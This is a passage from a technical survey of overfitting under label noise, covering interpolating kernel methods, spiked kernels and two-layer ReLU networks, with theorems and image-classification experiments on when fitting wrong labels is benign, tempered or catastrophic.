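The cluster theorem of Chatterji and Long does not conflict with the lower bound for interpolators, because its assumptions make that bound negligible. The theorem requires a dimension d above n², so n/d is below 1/n. Its clusters also move apart, so a tilted direction adds much less error. In the worked example with ‖μ‖² = 200, the classifier was accurate even though it was about 72 degrees from μ. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the same angle would put the mean score only 0.32 standard deviations from zero, and the classifier would disagree with the clean label on 37 per cent of inputs, compared with 16 per cent for the best direction.

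Benign overfitting can also occur with a fixed signal. In the two-level covariance of Muthukumar and colleagues, the calculation of survival and contamination used the labels only through the mean of yU, where U is the standardised coordinate that determines the label. If the labels follow a logistic model in U with s = 1, that mean is about 0.41, and the conditions for success are the same. For d = n³ and the other exponents used in the earlier table, tan²θ is about 12/√n, which gives an excess zero-one risk of about 0.001 at a million examples.

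By this heuristic calculation, the maximum-margin classifier is consistent along that sequence of distributions, and logistically consistent after rescaling. The conjectured constant lower bound therefore cannot hold for every covariance. The conjecture concerns variances that decay too quickly to provide the many weak directions that absorb the noise in the two-level model.

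## Kernels and small ReLU networks in fixed dimension

Collecting more data usually doesn't change the distribution of the inputs or their dimension. Kernel methods can interpolate any number of noisy examples in this setting, even when the inputs are one-dimensional. With the usual smooth kernels, however, the standard interpolating solution does not approach the optimum. A kernel with a narrow spike at distance zero avoids this problem. Most of the theorems about the failure of smooth kernels concern regression, and only part of their reasoning carries over to classification. Two-layer ReLU classifiers overfit in a tempered way on one-dimensional inputs, and benignly when the dimension grows fast enough with the sample size.

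In this section p is the flip rate and d the input dimension.

### Two interpolating solutions

A kernel classifier takes the sign of a score f(x) = Σ βᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is exp(−c‖x − x′‖), and a larger c makes it narrower. It is finite at distance zero, unlike the singular kernels of the nearest-neighbour section, and the algorithm has to solve for the coefficients βᵢ. Each such kernel defines a norm ‖f‖, which is large when f varies rapidly.

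For labels ±1, two interpolating scores matter:

- The *minimum-norm interpolator* has the smallest norm among functions with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Gradient descent on the squared loss approaches it when started from zero.
- The *hard-margin solution* has the smallest norm among functions with yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. A kernel score is linear in the kernel's features, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, unregularised gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of this solution.

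For the Laplace kernel exp(−c|x − x′|) on the real line, the hard-margin solution f and the minimum-norm interpolant of the labels are the same function. The squared norm is the integral of f′² + c²f², divided by 2c. Clipping f to [−1, 1] increases neither term of the integral, and the clipped function still satisfies every margin constraint, now with equality. Since the hard-margin solution is unique, clipping must leave it unchanged, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

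This function keeps its sign between neighbouring inputs with equal labels and crosses zero at the midpoint between neighbours with opposite labels. Training a Laplace kernel classifier with logistic loss on a line therefore leads to the one-nearest-neighbour rule for any kernel width, and the overfitting is tempered.

### How a smooth interpolator spreads a noisy label

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent for regression in every odd dimension. The responses are f₀(x) plus noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, where f₀ is smooth and not identically zero. The density of the inputs lies between two positive constants on the unit ball. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the interpolator's squared error exceeds a positive constant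 for all kernel widths c at once, so choosing the width after seeing the data does not make the interpolator consistent.

When c is at most of order n^(1/d), the argument runs as follows:

1. In odd dimensions, the norm of the Laplace kernel is a Sobolev norm, which adds up the integrals of squared derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2.
2. At least 90 per cent of the training inputs have a nearest neighbour at a distance of order n^(−1/d). An interpolator made of one separate bump per input gives an upper bound on the minimum norm.
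3. The difference between the interpolator and f₀ is +1 or −1 at every training input. Because the norm is limited, this difference cannot fall close to zero within a distance much shorter than n^(−1/d).
4. Each of these neighbourhoods has a probability of order 1/n. There are about n of them, so their total probability does not shrink.

For larger c, the kernel is so narrow that the interpolator falls towards zero between the training inputs. The interpolator's mean square is then at most two thirds that of f₀, so its squared error is at least 0.034 times the mean square of f₀.

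The theorem covers only the squared-loss interpolator. Its first argument suggests that a smooth classifier also repeats a wrong training label throughout a neighbourhood whose probability mass is of order 1/n, which would keep the excess zero-one risk positive. The second argument does not carry over, because the sign of a score determines the predicted label even when the score is close to zero. If c tends to infinity for a fixed sample, the nearest input's term dominates the sum, and both the hard-margin solution and the minimum-norm interpolator give the one-nearest-neighbour rule in any dimension.

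Linear regression suggests how the dimension matters. Kernel regression is linear regression on infinitely many features, and for the Laplace kernel the k-th largest feature variance falls like k^(−(d+1)/d). With Gaussian features, overfitting is benign only if the exponent is exactly 1 and a logarithmic factor is present. The Laplace kernel's exponent is 2 in one dimension, 1.33 in three and 1.01 in a hundred. Kernel features are not Gaussian, so the comparison is only heuristic.

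### Other kernels, and functions that nearly minimise the norm

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) studies a wide family of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. The inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid on a circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions, which gives exact formulas for the error.

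On a grid of N points, waves with frequencies i, i + N, i + 2N and so on have identical values at every training input. The minimum-norm interpolator divides whatever it fits among these *aliases*, in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients. Suppose a kernel gives equal weight to J aliases of each frequency and none to the rest. If the target is a single wave with mean square A, and the noise has variance σ², the formulas give an expected squared error of

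(1 − 1/J) A + σ²/J.

A narrow kernel corresponds to a large J, which suppresses both the noise and the signal. The error is a weighted average of A and σ², so no choice of J brings it below the smaller of the two.

For the three named kernels, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the error stays positive for every nonzero target with a square-integrable derivative and every width, even one chosen from the data. This result also covers only the squared-loss interpolator. In the toy model of Muthukumar and colleagues, the same sharing among aliases shrank the signal but did not change its sign, so a large squared error alone does not show that a classifier fails.

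Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum-norm solution. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) therefore proved inconsistency for every function whose average squared training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. The result covers gradient descent stopped too late and ridge regression with too small a penalty. It assumes Gaussian noise and a kernel whose norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order between d/2 and 3d/4. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz had already proved inconsistency over this range for exact minimum-norm interpolation.

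The hard-margin solution meets the norm condition because its norm is at most that of the minimum-norm interpolator, which satisfies all the hard-margin constraints. But the theorem does not cover the hard-margin solution, because binary labels do not have Gaussian noise and the solution's training scores may exceed 1.

Haas and colleagues also apply their result to the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks. Infinitely wide ReLU networks of fixed depth, trained on the squared loss until they fit part of the noise, are therefore inconsistent in fixed dimension. The survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, on one-dimensional data, interpolation with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network is close to drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. For labels ±1, the sign of such a function is again close to the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

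*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory beyond kernels, to norms that integrate the q-th power of the derivatives for any q ≥ 1. If an exact interpolator has a norm at most G times the minimum, its excess risk is at least a constant times a negative power of G. For the Sobolev space of the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, that power is −6, so allowing twice the minimum norm divides this lower bound by 64.

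Their assumptions allow labels of ±1 if η is smooth and stays away from 0 and 1. The minimum-norm score then does not converge to 2η − 1, the best score under squared loss. However, the theorem requires a continuous loss that is zero only where the score equals the label, which excludes the zero-one and logistic losses.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) cites Steinwart's result that a kernel support vector machine is consistent in fixed dimension if its penalty shrinks to zero slowly enough. The inconsistency comes from a penalty too small to stop the classifier from fitting the noise, not from the kernels themselves.

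### Adding a spike to the kernel

Haas and colleagues also showed how to interpolate consistently in any fixed dimension. They add a tall, very narrow kernel S to an ordinary smooth kernel K:

K(x, x′) + r S(x, x′), with S(x, x) = 1.

If S is narrow enough, it is almost zero between any two training inputs, so the matrix for the combined kernel is K + rI, where K is now the smooth kernel's matrix. The coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator are α = (K + rI)⁻¹y. Two cases then explain its behaviour:

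- At a typical fresh input the spikes contribute almost nothing. What remains is Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), which is ridge regression with the smooth kernel.
- At training input i the spike adds rαᵢ. Since Kα + rα = y, this is exactly the residual that ridge regression leaves there.

The closest two of n random inputs are a distance of order n^(−2/d) apart, so spikes narrower than this rarely overlap. Together they cover a share of the inputs of order 1/n or less. The interpolator is therefore consistent, like ridge regression, and with a suitable spike height and width it reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

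The proof by Haas and colleagues is for the squared loss, but logistic training also leads to a consistent classifier if the spikes do not overlap. The spikes play the role of the orthogonal weak features in Shamir's calculation, so the smooth part g of the hard-margin solution minimises

‖g‖² + (1/r) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))².

This is a regularised kernel classifier with the squared hinge loss, one of the methods that Steinwart proved consistent for suitable penalties. The sign of g decides the prediction at almost every new input. The logistic risk still diverges if training continues.

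A consistent interpolator of noisy labels must have steep slopes. At each mislabeled input, it must differ from the optimal function by a fixed amount. For the total volume of the affected regions to vanish, most of them must have a radius much smaller than n^(−1/d), so the slopes must be much larger than n^(1/d). With a million examples in the unit square, the spacing is about 0.001. A smooth interpolator needs slopes of order 1,000 to fit the noise, and a consistent one needs slopes that grow faster than n^(1/d) as more data arrives. Haas and colleagues therefore argue that smoothness matters more than dimension.

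### Spikes in the activation or the initial weights

A wide network can reproduce the spiked kernel with a different activation function. For inputs on a sphere, the kernel can be written as a power series Σ bᵢtⁱ in the inner product t. Simon and colleagues proved that if all bᵢ are nonnegative, this is the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network whose activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients ±√(bᵢ/(i + 1)). A narrow spike puts weight on very high powers of t, and with suitable signs, the corresponding polynomials sum to approximately a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave.

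In one experiment Haas and colleagues used the activation

ReLU(x) + 0.014 sin(100x + π/4)

in a network with 20,000 hidden units, trained on 15 noisy points on a circle. The plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted the points and stayed close to the optimal test error. When they put the trained weights into an ordinary ReLU network, the spikes disappeared and the smooth part remained. The consistency theorem applies to the infinitely wide limit, so for finite networks this is experimental evidence only.

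Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, changed the initial weights of finite networks with the standard ReLU. Almost all hidden units start out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, whose radius shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)) up to a logarithmic factor. These units fit the noise, and a small number of ordinary ones learn the smooth part. The paper proves that, for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the squared loss converges to an interpolating network whose excess risk tends to zero.

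The theorem only requires bounded responses, so it applies to labels of ±1. The score then converges to 2η − 1, and the resulting classifier is consistent for the zero-one risk. The theorem does not cover logistic training, and the width it gives as sufficient is at least of order n⁸, or about 10²⁴ units for a thousand examples. Park and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can develop such localised units when the initial weights do not depend on n.

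### A flipped label between two clean ones

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the networks that logistic training approaches. They used two-layer ReLU classifiers with bias terms and drew inputs uniformly from [0, 1]. Every clean label is +1, and noise flips each label with probability p.

Once gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has fitted all the labels, its direction approaches a *KKT point* of the margin problem, which is to minimise the sum of squared weights subject to a signed score of at least 1 on every example. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one, even locally. For large n, Kornowski and colleagues bound the disagreement e with the clean label, where c and C are constants:

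| Limit of training | Bounds on e |
|---|---|
| Any KKT point | cp⁵ ≤ e ≤ C√p |
| A local minimum of the margin problem | cp ≤ e ≤ Cp |

Both rows hold for every network wide enough to interpolate. When p is small, the overfitting is therefore tempered.

The fifth power comes from runs of five consecutive flipped points, which begin at a given point with probability p⁵. In every such run, the score must be negative along at least one segment between neighbours. The upper bound √p comes from uniform convergence. The labels change about pn times along the line, and the possible limits of training form a class with VC dimension of order pn, which gives an error of order √(pn/n) = √p. The usual obstruction to such bounds does not apply, because the bound only has to exceed p.

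To illustrate the second row, suppose there are clean points at 0.50 and 0.52 and a flipped one at 0.51. At a local minimum, the score rises in a straight line from −1 at 0.51 to +1 at 0.52, so the network predicts −1 from 0.51 to 0.515, half of the gap. A narrower dip would require steeper slopes and therefore larger weights. More data shortens the gaps but adds flipped points in the same proportion.

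With p = 0.2, a fraction p(1 − p)² = 0.128 of the gaps start at a flipped point with clean neighbours on both sides. The classifier is wrong on half of each such gap, so the disagreement is at least 0.064. The score stays positive between two neighbouring clean points, and these gaps make up 64 per cent of the line, so the disagreement is at most 0.36. The zero-one risk therefore settles between about 0.24 and 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

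### The height of the spikes

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analysed regression on the same interval. They studied the two-layer ReLU network that fits the responses exactly with the smallest weights, not counting a linear term, which is unpenalised. The network is piecewise linear, but keeping the weights small limits how much it bends, so it can overshoot.

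Suppose four neighbouring points at 0, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2, in arbitrary units, have labels −1, +1, +1 and −1. If the labels further out are suitable, the network extends the steep outer lines until they meet in the middle gap, where joining the points with straight lines would give a flat segment. The steep lines have slopes 20 and −20, so the score peaks at 11. Its sign is still correct, so the spike does not harm classification.

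In regression, the harm from overfitting depends on the error measure. The height of a spike is inversely proportional to the longer of the two outer gaps. Both outer gaps are shorter than a small fraction t of their typical length with probability of order t², so the mean of the q-th power of the height is finite only if q is below 2. Accordingly, Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for the absolute error (q = 1) and catastrophic for the squared error (q = 2), where the risk tends to infinity. On an evenly spaced grid, no gap is unusually short, and overfitting is tempered for both errors.

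The logistic loss of a score s is at most ln 2 + |s|, so if the clean label is constant and noise flips it at random, the result for the absolute error also bounds the logistic risk of this interpolator with high probability.

### From tempered to benign as the dimension grows

In high dimensions, Kornowski and colleagues find benign overfitting for the same constant clean label. The inputs are now uniform on a sphere, d is at least of order n² up to logarithmic factors, and p is below a constant. If training reaches a KKT point whose squared norm is within a factor of order 1/√p of the smallest possible, the disagreement with the clean label tends to zero.

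The bias terms explain the difference. The training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so a network with small biases has to fit each clean example separately, and its squared norm is at least of order n. Large positive biases give every input a positive score, so the network needs separate corrections only for the flipped examples, which requires a squared norm of order pn. This is smaller when p is small. A fresh input is nearly orthogonal to all the corrections, so the biases determine the sign of its score. By contrast, on a line, each correction extends to the midpoint of the gap between neighboring training inputs.

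This explanation depends on the clean label being constant, since a positive bias alone is then the Bayes classifier. Kornowski and colleagues prove that a network with k hidden units and no biases disagrees with the clean label on at least 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. With two units and at least one flipped label, the disagreement is at least one half. They also prove a theorem for arbitrary KKT points of networks with biases, but it requires p to be at most of order 1/k² and the dimension to be at least of order n⁴k⁴.

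Their experiments cover the dimensions in between. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on the logistic loss, using 500 or 2,000 examples. In low dimensions the disagreement was close to p, and it fell gradually towards zero as d increased relative to n. Overfitting was already close to benign at dimensions well below n². But for flip rates near one half, the disagreement stayed clearly above zero even in the highest dimension they tried. Networks with 50 and 3,000 units gave almost the same curves.

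Kornowski and colleagues leave open which type of overfitting occurs in ordinary ReLU networks in a fixed dimension above one. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a partial answer for regression with deep interpolating networks. When an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the labels by a bounded amount, the paper's error bound cannot fall below a level roughly proportional to that fraction. This is an upper bound on the error at a given sample size, so it limits how much harm overfitting can do but does not show that the networks are inconsistent.

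## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

Two-layer ReLU networks that interpolate noisy labels on one-dimensional inputs keep some excess error at every sample size. Several theorems show that when the dimension greatly exceeds the sample size, two-layer networks trained on the logistic loss can fit wrong labels and still come close to the Bayes risk. Experiments on images mostly resemble the low-dimensional case. When some training labels are wrong, the error of interpolating networks tends to level off above the optimum.

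In this section d is the input dimension, ν the flip rate, m the number of hidden units and α the step size.

### Two clusters and a leaky activation

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x).

Gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts the first-layer weights wⱼ, while the output weights aⱼ keep their random initial values of ±1/√m. The activation φ is a smoothed *leaky ReLU*, whose slope rises from γ for very negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, with γ between 0 and 1.

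The inputs form the same two clusters as in Chatterji and Long, centred at μ and −μ. The conditions on n, d, ‖μ‖ and ν are the same up to constants, so d must again far exceed both n² and n‖μ‖². In addition, the noise around each centre must have a strongly log-concave density, which gives it tails like those of a normal distribution, the step size must be at most of order 1/d², and the initial weights must be so small that the first step is larger than they are. The network can have any width m.

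With high probability, the network then fits every training label, its training loss tends to zero, and

P(Y ≠ sign f(X)) ≤ ν + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The exponent contains the factor n that was missing from Chatterji and Long's bound. For Gaussian noise and random flips, a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen shows that no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor.

The proof works because the network responds to each training example almost as a linear model would. A gradient step on example i changes the score at x by an amount proportional to

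(xᵢ·x) · (1/m) Σ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) φ′(wⱼ·x).

The second factor is 1 in a linear model and lies between γ² and 1 here, whatever the weights are. Each example therefore moves the score at x in the same direction as in a linear model, and by at least γ² times as much. An ordinary ReLU has slope zero for negative inputs, so the factor could be zero and the argument would fail.

As in the linear case, the danger is that examples with flipped labels come to dominate the updates. The weight of example i in the next update is gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))).

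1. At the start all scores are at most 1 in size, so no gᵢ is more than four times another.
2. The first step gives every training example a positive signed score, because its own contribution outweighs those of all the others. The network interpolates from then on.
3. Once the signed scores are positive, gᵢ is within a factor of two of exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)). The induction of Chatterji and Long then carries over, and the ratio gᵢ/gⱼ never exceeds a constant divided by γ².

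A small fraction of flipped examples therefore never contributes more than a small share of the update. As a result, the mean signed score on fresh clean inputs is at least a constant times γ²‖μ‖²√(n/d)·‖W‖, where W is the first-layer weight matrix. The factor √n comes from treating the examples as nearly orthogonal vectors instead of adding their lengths. The score changes by at most ‖W‖ per unit of distance in x, so under strongly log-concave noise it is rarely far from its mean, which gives the error bound.

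This bound holds after every step, so early stopping is not needed for classification. The logistic risk still diverges for a fixed training set, as it did for linear scores. If each label flips at random with probability ν, the flipped cases contribute at least ν times the mean signed score on clean inputs to the risk. That mean grows at least in proportion to ‖W‖, which tends to infinity as the training loss tends to zero.

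### An exactly linear boundary

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) obtained similar results by analyzing only the endpoint of training. They used the unsmoothed leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(γz, z). Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps then converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. If the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, the network at any such point has exactly the same decision boundary as a linear classifier.

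A short calculation shows why. At a KKT point, each weight vector has the form

wⱼ = aⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0.

1. Take a unit with a positive output weight. Near-orthogonality makes the i-th term dominate the product wⱼ·xᵢ, so this product has the same sign as yᵢ.
2. The slope φ′ is therefore 1 at positive examples and γ at negative ones. This is true of every unit with a positive output weight, so all of them share one weight vector v. The units with negative output weights share another vector u, with the slopes reversed.
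3. The network has equally many units of each sign, so f(x) is a positive multiple of φ(v·x) − φ(u·x). Since φ is increasing, the sign of f(x) is the sign of (v − u)·x.
4. Subtracting the two formulas gives v − u = ((1 + γ)/√m) Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

The classifier is thus a weighted sum of signed examples, like the linear maximum-margin classifier. Suppose the largest weight λᵢ is at most τ times the smallest. In a cluster where a fraction ν of the labels are flipped, the clean examples outweigh the flipped ones if 1 − ν > ντ, or equivalently ν < 1/(1 + τ). The paper bounds τ by slightly more than γ⁻² and states its theorems for flip rates up to 0.49γ². This limit is about 12 per cent for γ = 0.5 and 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.1. It probably comes from the proof, because if the inputs are exactly orthogonal and equally long, the KKT conditions make all the λᵢ equal, whatever γ is.

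Frei, Vardi and colleagues also cover new distributions. In one, the inputs form several nearly orthogonal clusters, each with its own clean label. In another, the inputs form a single cloud in dimension d, and the clean label is the sign of one coordinate. That coordinate has variance d^ρ, with ρ between ½ and 1, and the others have variance 1. When d is of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), the excess error is of order d^(½−ρ), up to logarithmic factors. For ρ = ¾, d is of order n⁴ and the excess error is about 1/n.

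These results hold for any width and any initial weights, but they describe only the limiting direction, not how many training steps are needed. They also require the label flips to be random, whereas the 2022 theorem allows an adversary to choose them.

### A target that no linear rule can learn

In both papers, the best rule is linear, and the networks learn a linear or nearly linear rule. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves benign overfitting for a target that requires a nonlinear boundary. Positive examples come from two Gaussian clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁, and negative examples from two centred at μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. Any linear rule through the origin gets half the clean labels wrong, because its accuracy on one cluster equals its error rate on the opposite one.

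The network has ordinary ReLU units without bias terms, and gradient descent again trains only the first layer. With high probability, training goes through these stages:

| Step t | Training labels | Error on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all fitted | close to ½ |
| from about n^0.01 to √n | all fitted | at most exp(−c n^2.01) |

After one step, the weights of each unit are approximately proportional to its output weight aⱼ times the sum of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ that activated it. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z for a ReLU, the units with positive and negative output weights combine into a linear score proportional to Σ yᵢ xᵢ·x. In high dimensions this score fits any labels, but it cannot solve the XOR problem, so overfitting is catastrophic at this point.

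Further steps break the symmetry. By chance, each unit initially responds to more examples from one of two opposite clusters than from the other. Suppose a unit with a positive output weight responds to more examples from the cluster at μ₁. These examples mostly have positive labels, so every step pushes the unit further towards μ₁. A unit with the same initial bias but a negative output weight is pushed back instead. After t steps, the average component along μ₁ grows like t for positive units, and more slowly by a factor of about √(ln n / n) for negative units. Once the difference is large enough, the network recognises all four clusters. Xu and colleagues call this delayed improvement *grokking*, a term for when a network starts to generalise long after fitting the training set.

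The assumptions require ‖μ₁‖² to be at least of order n^0.51 √d and d to be at least of order n²‖μ₁‖², so d must be at least of order n^5.02. Even with all constants set to one, 100 examples would require about ten billion dimensions. The guarantee also ends after √n steps, because the proof requires the weights gᵢ to stay nearly equal. The paper leaves open what happens with longer training.

After √n steps, the network is still early in training. The step size α is at most of order 1/(nd), and each step changes the score at a typical input by at most about αd, so typical scores are at most of order 1/√n. The network classifies nearly perfectly, but its implied probabilities are all close to one half. Its logistic risk is therefore close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the optimum for ν = 0.1 is about 0.325. The training loss is also close to ln 2, even though every training score has the same sign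 as its label.

### Signal and noise in separate patches

Yuan Cao, Zixiang Chen and colleagues analysed two-layer convolutional networks in 2022. According to Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, each input in the model has two patches, one with a signal that determines the label and one with only noise. The interpolating network has almost no test error if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold, and generalises poorly below it. The theorem requires the input dimension to be at least m².

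The labels in this model contain no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero and interpolation fits no wrong labels. Overfitting is harmful below the threshold because the network uses the noise patches to fit correct labels. According to Xu and colleagues, Yiwen Kou and colleagues extended the analysis in 2023 to flipped labels and the standard ReLU.

A linear calculation suggests where such a threshold comes from. If a single filter equals the sum of all signed patches and the noise has unit variance, the classifier is accurate when n‖μ‖⁴/d is large and close to guessing when this ratio is small, as with two clusters. A nonlinear activation can change the exact form of the threshold.

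Flipped labels also take longer to fit when the signal is strong. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, a 2025 paper, simulated 100 examples with 2,000-dimensional noise patches, a signal of length 20 and a flip rate of 0.1. Training had two distinct stages with flipped labels, whereas signal learning dominated without them. In the linear sum, a flipped example contributes about 2,400 to its own signed score, while the signals of the other examples contribute about −32,400. The sum therefore cannot fit the flipped labels, and a network can fit them only after giving them much more weight. In the theorem of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, one step is enough because d exceeds n‖μ‖², which would require at least 40,000 dimensions in this simulation.

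### Stopping a shallow network early

In 2021 Ziwei Ji, Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky showed that wide two-layer ReLU networks trained on the logistic loss approach the smallest possible logistic risk if training is stopped at a suitable time. Their result holds under general distributions and does not require separated clusters or high dimension. By the comparison inequality, such networks are also calibrated and consistent. As in the linear logistic model, stopping limits how far the weights move, so uniform convergence arguments still apply.

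The theorem therefore covers the noisy, fixed-dimensional problems that the interpolation results leave out, but its networks do not interpolate. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett cite the same work as showing that rules that interpolate locally are suboptimal when the input is one-dimensional.

| Result | Best rule | Dimension | Stage of training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett | linear | above n² and n‖μ‖² | every step after the start | small constant fraction, possibly adversarial |
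| Frei, Vardi and colleagues | linear | high enough for nearly orthogonal inputs | limiting direction | random, up to 0.49γ² |
| Xu and colleagues | XOR of four clusters | order n^5.02 or more | up to √n steps | small constant fraction, random |
| Cao, Chen and colleagues | set by the signal patch | at least m² | after interpolation | none |
| Ji, Li and Telgarsky | general | no growth with n required | before interpolation | general label noise |

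The interpolation theorems relax the earlier assumption of a linear score, and one also relaxes that of a linear target, but they still assume high dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues note that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the dimension d to be well above the number of examples n. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett leave open what happens when the network has enough parameters to interpolate but n exceeds d.

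### Recent experiments on image data

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) tested whether fitting random labels harms networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their training set had 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 of cars with random labels. They trained networks with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per image on the squared loss for 1,500 passes through the data, and measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

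Two-layer networks and models with fixed random features became less accurate as they fitted the car labels. The larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car label, and then stayed close to it. A second experiment used the logistic loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and five architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each. The test error again leveled off near its lowest value, while the training loss kept falling for up to 2,000 passes.

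Random labels on cars are a mild test, however, because η equals one half for a car, so either prediction is equally good. Fitting these labels can do harm only by changing predictions for cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also gave random labels to a fifth of the cats and dogs. Half of these labels are correct by chance, so the flip rate is about 0.1. With the logistic loss, the test error of all five architectures still stayed near its minimum. With the squared loss, the deeper networks deteriorated less than the shallow ones, but some of them became visibly worse late in training.

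These results show that stopping early would have reduced the error only slightly. The error could still have been well above the Bayes risk, because wrong labels may have raised the whole error curve, including its minimum.

The same paper proves that interpolation can beat every stopping time in a kernel model with squared loss. A fraction ε of the labels is random, the rest follow a linear rule, and n/d stays constant. In this limit the kernel matrix behaves like a linear kernel plus b times the identity, up to scale. The identity part helps to fit the training labels but does not affect predictions at fresh inputs, much like the spikes that Haas and colleagues added to a kernel. At fresh inputs, the fully trained classifier therefore equals ridge regression with penalty b. The best value is

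b∗ = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π),

which is 1.45 for ε = 0.2. If b is smaller, early stopping helps. If b is larger, the error falls until the end of training but stays above the optimum for this family. At b = b∗, the interpolating classifier has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any time.

Even this best classifier has an excess error that depends on n/d. For ε = 0.2, the paper's formula gives an error on clean labels of 0.31 when n = d, 0.12 when n = 10d and 0.04 when n = 100d. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network might learn features that have a similar effect.

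Whether a network interpolates can depend on the optimiser. In the experiments in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small batches of examples, fitted clean labels after a median of 18 passes through the training data and noisy labels after 113 to 122. Under the optimiser Adam with a constant learning rate, no run with noisy labels reached interpolation. A low test error after a fixed number of passes may therefore mean only that the network has not yet fitted the wrong labels.

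### Label noise in the predictions

Interest in these experiments goes back to 2017, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit training sets in which a large share of the labels is random. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from this finding. The finding does not determine how the networks predict on new inputs when only some labels are wrong.

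Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal found in 2020 that interpolating networks reproduce label noise in their predictions. If a tenth of the training labels are flipped, the network mislabels roughly a tenth of new inputs, even on an otherwise easy task. The one-nearest-neighbour rule does the same in the limit of infinite training data.

Mallinar and colleagues measured how this depends on the sample size n. They trained a large residual network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with training labels flipped at various rates, until it interpolated. The error on clean test labels rose with the flip rate, and at each rate it settled at a positive value as n grew. The same happened with all ten classes, and in a synthetic problem where the inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions and every clean label was +1. The synthetic problem had no class boundary to learn, so flipped labels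 caused all of the error.

They also compared stopped and interpolating networks on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers. With early stopping, the test error approached zero as n grew, even at sizeable flip rates. With interpolation, it quickly approached a roughly straight line when plotted against the flip rate. In the classification experiments as a whole, these lines had a slope of about one. A slope of exactly one would give the following values on a task with no other source of error:

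| Flip rate ν | Error on clean labels | Zero-one risk, 2ν(1 − ν) | Excess risk, ν(1 − 2ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The excess risk is largest at a flip rate of one quarter. Above that rate, the Bayes risk rises faster than the network's risk.

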